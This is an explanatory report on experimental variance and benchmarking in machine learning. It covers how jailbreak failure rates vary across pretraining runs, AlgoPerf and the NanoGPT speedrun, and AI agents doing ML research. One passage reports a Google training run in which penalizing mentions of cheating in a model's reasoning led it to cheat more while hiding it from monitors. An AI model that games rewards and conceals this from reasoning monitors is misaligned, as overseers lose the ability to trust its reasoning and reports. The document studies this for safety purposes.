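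The team gave every base model the same further training, including safety training, with two post-training seeds that changed only the order of the examples. This produced 150 models with a billion parameters each. The team collected 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 prompts designed to get around safety training, and recorded how often the model failed to refuse. They calculated how closely these failure rates matched between pairs of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

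| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 0.982 to 0.985 |
| Only the data recipe | 0.811 | 0.804 to 0.817 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.766 to 0.788 |

A new pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 recipes. When a model fails on a prompt at least nine times in ten, another model from the same base model does too in 75.0% of cases, compared with 60.9% for a model from another pretraining run on the same data. So which prompts a model fails on depends much more on its pretraining run than on its data recipe, at least among these recipes.

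Reusing the seed does little to reproduce the run. The team pretrained one of the models twice more with the same seed, data and starting weights. The average correlation among the three models was 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models trained on that data with different seeds. Calculations on graphics processors can differ slightly from run to run even with a fixed seed, and those differences were apparently enough to change the course of training. Matching seeds would therefore remove little of the noise from a comparison of these pretraining methods.

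The automated grader often marked refusals as failures. It gave an average failure rate of 52.8%, which the team corrected to 27.8% using human labels. But the correlations don't seem to depend on that error. When two of the researchers labelled answers from four models themselves, pairs from the same base model again correlated more strongly than pairs from different base models. The difference was 0.156 (interval 0.036 to 0.294).

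### How often a model fails

Correlations ignore the overall level. If one model fails ten percentage points more often than another on every prompt, the two are perfectly correlated. Chang and colleagues therefore also divided up the variance in the models' average failure rates:

| Source of variance | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
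| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The data recipe affects how often a model fails much more than which prompts it fails on. The intervals for the data recipe, the pretraining run and the post-training seed overlap widely, so their ranking is uncertain. But even at the lower limits, the pretraining run and the post-training seed account for a substantial share of the variation, which a study of one model per recipe would wrongly attribute to the data.

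To plan a better study, write a model's failure rate as

failure rate = average for the data recipe + deviation of the base model + deviation of the post-training run

Suppose a team has m base models for one recipe and post-trains each of them with k seeds. All k models from one base model share its deviation, so only new base models can average that part out. The post-training deviations are different in all m × k models. The squared standard error of the team's average is therefore

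base-model variance / m + post-training variance / (m × k)

Chang and colleagues report that a single model estimates its recipe's average failure rate with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. Squaring this gives a total variance of 11.8, which divides in the ratio 32 to 19 into about 7.4 for base models and 4.4 for post-training. The division is approximate because the team corrected the failure rates for the judge's errors before calculating the shares but not before calculating the standard error.

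| Base models | Post-training seeds for each | Models in total | Squared standard error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 11.8 | 3.44 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 8.5 | 2.92 |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 7.4 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 5.9 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.9 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 3.2 | 1.79 |

Two base models with one seed each give a more precise average than four seeds on one base model, with half as many models to post-train and test. Their average is more precise than even an unlimited number of seeds on one base model would give, because adding seeds doesn't reduce the 7.4. Ordinary seed studies have the same limit when all their runs share a data split.

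Two base models give a more precise estimate than four seeds whenever the post-training variance is less than twice the base-model variance. Here the estimated ratio is about 0.6. The true ratio could exceed two only if both variance shares were near the unfavourable ends of their intervals.

An obvious objection is that a new base model costs far more than a new post-training run. The formula can take this into account. If a base model costs c times as much as post-training it once, the most precise average for a given budget comes from using about

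k = √( c × post-training variance / base-model variance )

seeds for each base model. With c at 100, that is √(100 × 4.4 / 7.4), or about eight seeds. When a public collection already offers several base models for the same data, their pretraining costs the team nothing, and it should use as many of them as possible before adding seeds.

Comparing two data recipes is harder than measuring one. With one model per recipe, the difference has a standard error of √2 × 3.44 = 4.9 points, which is larger than the 3.5-point standard deviation of the recipes' averages. These single-model comparisons rank the two recipes in the opposite order from their six-model averages 23.4% of the time. Detecting a 3.5-point difference with 80% power would take about 15 base models per recipe, each post-trained once, according to the formula for two simple groups used for named-entity recognition.

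### Laboratories that can train only once

No developer is likely to pretrain its largest model 15 times. Even a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 15,000 GPU-hours per run, according to Chang and colleagues.

A developer can check whether the model it is about to release is safe by testing that model directly, without those repetitions. The correlation of 0.984 suggests that many of the weaknesses it finds will remain if it repeats the same post-training on the same base model. After a new pretraining run, it should search for weaknesses again, even if the data and the safety training haven't changed. Chang and colleagues found this pattern in models with up to a billion parameters, and it may be weaker or stronger in the largest ones.

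Developers also have to choose training methods. For example, they read the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer to see whether the model is cheating. They could penalize the model for writing about a shortcut, but it might then learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the written reasoning.

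Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, features of the answers associated with cheating became 26% more common, while words related to cheating became 61% less common. The share of cheating that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

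Only one run was affected, so the conclusion that the penalty caused the model's silence about cheating depends on other evidence. Signs of cheating rose while mentions of it fell, but both should have fallen if the penalty had simply taught the model to cheat less. Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned cheating about equally often throughout training, so training without pressure on the reasoning doesn't seem to cause the drop by itself.

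That second run matters because silent cheating can have other causes. In the open reproduction of Anthropic's experiment, a penalty for moving too far from the starting model also led models to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt.

The idea also had support before Google's accident. The Cognitive Revolution's *Scaling "Thinking"*, an interview with a Google researcher, mentions that OpenAI had argued against this kind of training pressure in a paper on hidden cheating. The result is also what one would expect from the training rule, because penalizing visible words gives the model a direct incentive to leave them out.

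The 61% drop is a poor measure of how much cheating became hidden. For every 100 times the model cheated at the start, it openly mentioned about 89 and was silent about 11. If the 26% increase applies to the number of times the model cheated, there would be 126 cases by the end, and it would have mentioned 80 and been silent about 46. Open cheating would have fallen by only about 10%, and silent cheating would have quadrupled. The model may have kept mentioning many of its shortcuts but used fewer of the words that Google counted.

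Neither run shows how much these numbers would vary with another seed, and runs described as "comparable" may still differ in other ways. Google also analysed an existing run instead of designing an experiment, so nobody had fixed the measurements in advance. The evidence is enough to support Google's decision not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning, because that decision requires only a realistic risk of hidden cheating. Predicting how much cheating such a penalty would hide in a frontier model would require more evidence. Since the affected run was small, Google could probably repeat it with several matched seeds, with and without the penalty, at two or three model sizes. As with optimizers, a trend across small models still might not hold for a much larger one.

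## AlgoPerf and the NanoGPT speedrun: contests whose entries are methods

In M4, as in most contests, each team ran its own program and submitted the outputs. In AlgoPerf, run by a working group of the industry consortium MLCommons, teams submit a training algorithm, and the organizers use it to train networks they choose. The NanoGPT speedrun also ranks training programs, but entrants can change almost the whole pipeline, including the network. Both AlgoPerf and the speedrun require evidence from repeated training runs, which makes it hard to win with one lucky model.

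### AlgoPerf's rules

The first competition worked as follows, according to Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*:

1. The organizers fixed eight training problems, called workloads. They cover image classification, speech recognition, translation, MRI reconstruction, advertising clicks and the properties of molecules. Each has a fixed dataset, network, loss function, target score and time limit.
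2. Each team submitted code for updating the weights, setting up the optimizer, choosing the examples in each batch and setting the batch size. Only the batch size could depend on the workload.
3. The organizers ran every entry on the same type of machine, with eight Nvidia V100 GPUs, and measured how long it took to reach each target on validation data.
4. Once the entries were final, the organizers drew six variants of the workloads, for example with a different activation function. An entry that failed on a variant, or was far too slow, lost its result on the original workload. This discouraged teams from fitting their algorithms to the eight known problems.

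AlgoPerf has two tracks with different rules for tuning. In the external tuning track, a team supplies either a range of hyperparameters or a list of five settings, the same for every workload. The organizers try five settings and keep the fastest time. They do this five times, with new seeds each time, and use the median of the five best times. In the self-tuning track, nobody may tune by hand for a workload. Each of the five repetitions is a single run with three times the usual time limit, and any tuning the algorithm does counts towards its time.

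Because the score is the median of five repetitions, an entry has to reach the target in at least three of them. On ResNet-50, an image network, only one entry in the external track did so. The baseline and the eventual winner each reached the target at least once, so either could have succeeded in a contest with one run per entry.

### Performance profiles

AlgoPerf combines the workloads with a performance profile, which shows how often an algorithm comes close to the fastest time. For algorithm s and a factor τ of at least 1,

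ρ(s, τ) = share of workloads on which (time of s / fastest time of any entry) ≤ τ

The benchmark score is the area under this curve, scaled so that an algorithm that is fastest on every workload scores 1:

score of s = area under ρ(s, τ) from τ = 1 to τ_max / (τ_max − 1)

The competition counted anything slower than four times the fastest entry as a failure, so τ_max is 4. Here is an invented example with two algorithms and three workloads:

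| Workload | Hours for A | Hours for B | Ratio for A | Ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 10 | 15 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Speech | 20 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Translation | 12 | Failed | 1 | – |

A's profile starts at 2/3, because A is fastest on two of the three workloads, and rises to 1 at τ = 2. B's starts at 1/3, rises to 2/3 at τ = 1.5 and stays there. The area is easiest to calculate one workload at a time, because a ratio of r contributes (4 − r)/3 and a failure contributes nothing:

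score of A = (1 + 2/3 + 1) / 3 = 0.89

score of B = (5/6 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.61

A failure therefore costs as much as being four times slower than the best entry.

### Results of the first competition

Ten teams entered. The baseline in both tracks was NadamW, a close relative of AdamW, with settings the organizers tuned for each track. Distributed Shampoo, an optimizer that works on whole weight matrices, won the external tuning track. The table shows five of the eleven algorithms in that track. The scores are recalculated from the published times, which are rounded.

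| Algorithm | Workloads with a valid result | Average time saved against baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed Shampoo | 7 | 28% | 0.78 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW | 6 | 27% | 0.71 |
| Generalized Adam | 6 | 11% | 0.64 |
| NadamW (baseline) | 6 | 0% | 0.57 |
| CASPR Adaptive | 4 | 24% | 0.47 |

CASPR shows why the organizers don't rank by average time. It came third on that measure with valid results on only half the workloads, because the average treats a failed run as if it had reached the target just after the time limit.

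A 28% saving is a speedup of about 1.4 times. Shampoo beat the baseline on all seven workloads where it had a valid result, so its win over the baseline is convincing.

Shampoo's win over Schedule-Free AdamW is much less secure. Shampoo was only about 2% faster on average, and most of its lead in the score comes from the molecule workload. Schedule-Free AdamW reached the target on that workload but took five times as long as CASPR on the variant, so its result did not count. If it had counted, Schedule-Free AdamW would have scored about 0.77. If CASPR had not entered, the time limit on the variant would have been looser, and based on the published times, Schedule-Free AdamW would have been level with Shampoo or slightly ahead. A performance profile compares each entry with the fastest competitor, so one team's entry can change the order of two others.

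Kasimbeg and colleagues left out one workload at a time to test how much the ranking depends on the choice of workloads. The winners stayed the same in all but one case. Judging by the published times, that case is the molecule workload, and Schedule-Free AdamW would have won without it.

A different version of Schedule-Free AdamW won the self-tuning track, taking 8% less time than the baseline, which no other entry beat. On the seven workloads that both completed, this version was also about 10% faster than the external track's baseline, which could try five settings in parallel. Shampoo, with its five settings, was about 24% faster still.

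### Optimizers that set their own learning rate

Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025), in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, used AlgoPerf's self-tuning track to study optimizers that choose their own learning rate, such as Prodigy and Mechanic. These methods did poorly with the default settings from the literature. The team then searched for settings of the remaining hyperparameters, such as weight decay, that worked well across all the workloads at once.

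The best of the new methods improved greatly, but NadamW still finished slightly ahead after a similar search. The new methods would have looked successful if compared only with their own earlier results. The calibrated baseline shows that most of their gain came from better default settings, which an older optimizer could use just as well. The new methods still needed a suitable training length or a schedule for lowering the learning rate, and the best choice differed between workloads.

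This doesn't conflict with the win for Schedule-Free AdamW, which removes the schedule instead of the learning rate. The team chose its settings and tested them on the same eight workloads, so the scores may overstate how well these methods would do on a new problem.

### What AlgoPerf can establish, and at what cost

AlgoPerf supports a stronger claim about methods than a leaderboard of trained models does. The organizers ran every algorithm themselves, with equal tuning budgets and several seeds, so a team could not gain an advantage by tuning its rivals' algorithms less carefully than its own.

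The results are weaker evidence about components. Kasimbeg and colleagues conclude that the competition validated non-diagonal preconditioning, Shampoo's way of using whole matrices. But the winning entry also included five settings chosen by its team and a program written for speed, and nobody ran the same entry with only the preconditioning removed. The organizers acknowledge that a contest can measure only specific implementations, not the abstract ideas behind them. Entrants also choose their own methods, as in M4, so part of a gap between two entries may reflect the teams' skill.

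The results also don't show anything about much larger models. None of the eight workloads trains a language model to predict the next token. Entrants knew each target and time limit in advance, so unlike someone with a new problem, they had a rough idea of how long to train.

Fair timing took a lot of engineering. Entrants could use either JAX or PyTorch, software frameworks whose defaults differ in details such as the starting weights. Before the organizers improved the PyTorch versions of the workloads, speed gaps between the frameworks could reach 60%. Afterwards, most gaps were within 12%, and neither framework had a large overall advantage. The remaining gaps are smaller than Shampoo's 28% lead but larger than the 2% between first and second place.

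The competition used about 49,000 hours on eight-GPU machines, or 394,000 GPU-hours. To save computing time, the organizers had already cut the number of settings per repetition from 20 to 5. They now propose shorter time limits, three repetitions instead of five, and one or two new workloads in place of the six variants, whose benefit they think doesn't justify the computing time. Fewer repetitions would make the contest somewhat noisier. An algorithm that reaches a target 80% of the time would fail the median rule about 10% of the time with three repetitions, compared with 6% with five.

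AlgoPerf's design paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), called the benchmark "far from perfect" and invited critics of its design to join the working group. Adding language models would answer one of the main objections to the first competition, though the models would have to be small enough for the organizers to train hundreds of times.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Keller Jordan runs the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. They may change the network, the optimizer and the low-level code, but not the stream of training text. METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the record time fell 31-fold, from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds). In June 2026,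 a post by Yiping Wang (2026) reported a new record of 77.34 seconds.

A run this short uses only about ten GPU-minutes, so repetition is cheap. By early 2025, the rules in *modded nanogpt*, the project's code repository, required enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that the mean loss was no higher than 3.28. The usual calculation divides the margin below the target by its standard error:

t = (3.28 − average loss) / (standard deviation / √number of runs)

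For example, Du and Su (2026), in *The Newton-Muon Optimizer*, trained a model four times with Muon and got an average loss of 3.2787 with a standard deviation of 0.0031. Those runs would not qualify, because they give t = 0.85 and p = 0.23. Four runs with their own optimizer averaged 3.2739 with a standard deviation of 0.0005, which would qualify easily.

The test is a good defence against submitting a lucky run, but it doesn't account for failed attempts. If contestants try 100 variants whose true loss is just above 3.28, about one will pass by chance. They can guard against this by testing the chosen variant again with new seeds.

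A record also provides little evidence about which component deserves the credit. METR classified the changes behind each record and found that relatively simple ones, such as adopting a newly released software library, accounted for about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes with rough estimates of the time each saved. The ten changes to the learning method saved about 19 seconds, and the six engineering changes saved about 9.

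To isolate Muon's contribution, *modded nanogpt remixed* trained one standard network with each optimizer and tuned both baselines. Training took 10 minutes 15 seconds with Adam and 6 minutes 7 seconds with Muon. This 1.7-fold speedup is larger than the 1.4-fold maximum Wen and colleagues measured over AdamW. Differences in the network and in tuning could both contribute to the gap.

The speedrun has other limits as a guide to AI research. METR points out that the public history leaves out ideas that failed, and that training a model with 124 million parameters may differ greatly from training one with 100 billion. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* adds that the speedrun "suffers from benchmark hacking". Some ideas do carry over to much larger models, as Muon has, but a developer can't tell from a record alone which ones will.

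### A record tuned around Muon

Each speedrun record usually builds on the previous one. Contestants keep a change if it helps the current program, and since late 2024 that program has used Muon. The learning rates, schedules and network details have therefore come to suit Muon, which puts optimizers that need different settings at a disadvantage.

Du and Su faced this problem with Newton-Muon, which adjusts Muon's update using statistics of each layer's inputs. They compared the two optimizers inside three programs that had previously set records. The short track uses the usual target loss of 3.28, while the medium track trains a larger model to a loss of 2.92.

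| Program | Runs per optimizer | Loss with Muon | Loss with Newton-Muon | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short track, record 4 | 1 | 3.2793 | 3.2611 | 0.0182 |
| Short track, record 28 (similar program) | 4 | 3.2787 | 3.2739 | 0.0048 |
| Medium track, record 17 | 3 | 2.9196 | 2.9183 | 0.0013 |

In Record 4, which dates from shortly after Muon's introduction, Newton-Muon reached Muon's final loss in 6% fewer steps and about 4% less time. Its advantage was much smaller in the later programs, which Du and Su describe as heavily optimized around the original Muon. They left almost all the settings of those programs unchanged.

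The early comparison may instead overstate Newton-Muon's advantage, because Du and Su describe a search over its learning rate and three of its other settings but no similar search for Muon. With equal tuning, the advantage may therefore fall between the early and late results. Later records may also already include changes that achieve some of what Newton-Muon does, in which case retuning would not restore the full gain.

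In the program similar to record 28, all four Newton-Muon runs beat all four Muon runs. If the optimizers were equally good, one optimizer's runs would all beat the other's about 3% of the time. On the medium track, the difference is small enough to be noise.

The way contestants screen ideas can add to a new method's disadvantage. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), a contestant's account of setting a record, describes testing each idea once, which eliminated about a third of them, and then running the rest eight times. This saves computing time and works well for ideas that fit the existing settings, but a method that needs a different learning rate can fail its only test for that reason alone.

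### Fixing everything except the optimizer

Track 3, a newer part of the speedrun, is closer to AlgoPerf. It fixes the network and data, and contestants compete to reach the target loss in the fewest steps by changing only the optimizer and settings such as the learning rate, schedule and starting weights. A separate *Leaderboard* built on this track lists April 2026 baselines of 3,500 steps for Muon and 5,625 for AdamW. Because step counts ignore how long each step takes, they remove the effect of fast code but also favour optimizers whose updates take more computation.

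Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the AI agents Codex and Claude Code worked on this track for two weeks. They did about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 GPU-hours. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

This 2% gain came mostly from combining and tuning existing methods. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents could not improve on the baseline. In a post collected on Backlist, a contestant reported that new hyperparameters alone had cut Muon's total from 3,325 steps to 3,250, also about 2%.

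The agents also made mistakes that human researchers make. They sometimes tested a new optimizer without first retuning the learning rate. Prime Intellect thinks this led them to abandon good ideas too early, such as SOAP and Shampoo in the first session. SOAP later became part of the record-setting program. The agents rarely removed old components unless told to. When Claude Code did remove some from its final program and retuned the rest, it saved about 20 steps, a third of its lead over the human record.

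### When an AI agent may only tune

If an agent improves a published model, it may have found a better method or just better settings for the old one. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents the best published models from 20 scientific benchmarks, such as predicting forest carbon and finding cone-shaped hills on Mars. Each agent had 12 hours and eight H200 GPUs to improve the model, without access to the test data.

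At least one of four agents improved on every published model. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved an average relative improvement of 10.4%, which falls to 5.4% without two of the benchmarks.

For six benchmarks, Zhong and colleagues added a control. The same agent got the same time and computing power, but it could change only the hyperparameters listed in the original configuration, using an automatic search. The table compares this control with four unrestricted runs. The last column shows whether the original researchers had tuned the published model.

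| Benchmark | Unrestricted agent, mean gain | Standard deviation | Tuning only, gain | Published model tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT (changing stars) | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.2% | Yes |
| DART-Eval (DNA) | 6.1% | 0.3 | 2.7% | No |
| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | 7.5% | 0.3 | 3.5% | No |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | 11.6% | 0.7 | 1.4% | Yes |
| Mars-Bench (Mars images) | 45.9% | 1.5 | 4.3% | Yes |
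| PFDelta (power grids) | 47.9% | 19.6 | 4.6% | Yes |

The control is a tuned baseline with the same budget as the new method. On Mars-Bench, for example, tuning the old model gained 4.3%, so the remaining 41.6 points must come from something other than tuning.

The remainder still doesn't measure scientific originality. On Mars-Bench, the agent's main change was to replace the original object detector with another existing one. On PFDelta, it turned the evaluation measure into part of the training loss, which comes closer to a new idea for that problem. Zhong and colleagues attribute most of the gains across the 20 benchmarks to routine engineering.

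The unrestricted agent could also combine several models or train a larger one, so part of its advantage may come from a final model that uses more compute. Finding the cause would require ablations with fresh tuning. Tuning may also be able to do more than the control showed, because the control covered only the hyperparameters listed in the configuration, and a search algorithm chose their values. An expert might have tuned more of the training procedure.

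The agent needs repeated runs, just as a training method does. Four runs on PFDelta produced gains of 64.4%, 65.3%, 32.5% and 29.4%, because the agent found the key change to the loss in only two of the runs. The main results use the 64.4% run. Zhong and colleagues report just one result per benchmark for tuning alone, which is enough to establish the large gaps but not the small one on ATAT.

Tuning seems to explain more of the gain when the starting model was untuned. Tuning alone recovered almost half of the gain on DART-Eval and TIDMAD, whose published models used fixed, untuned settings. It recovered only 9% to 12% on CheMixHub, Mars-Bench and PFDelta, where the original researchers had already searched for good hyperparameters. Eight of the 14 benchmarks without a control also started from untuned models, so tuning could account for a larger part of the agents' gains on those eight.
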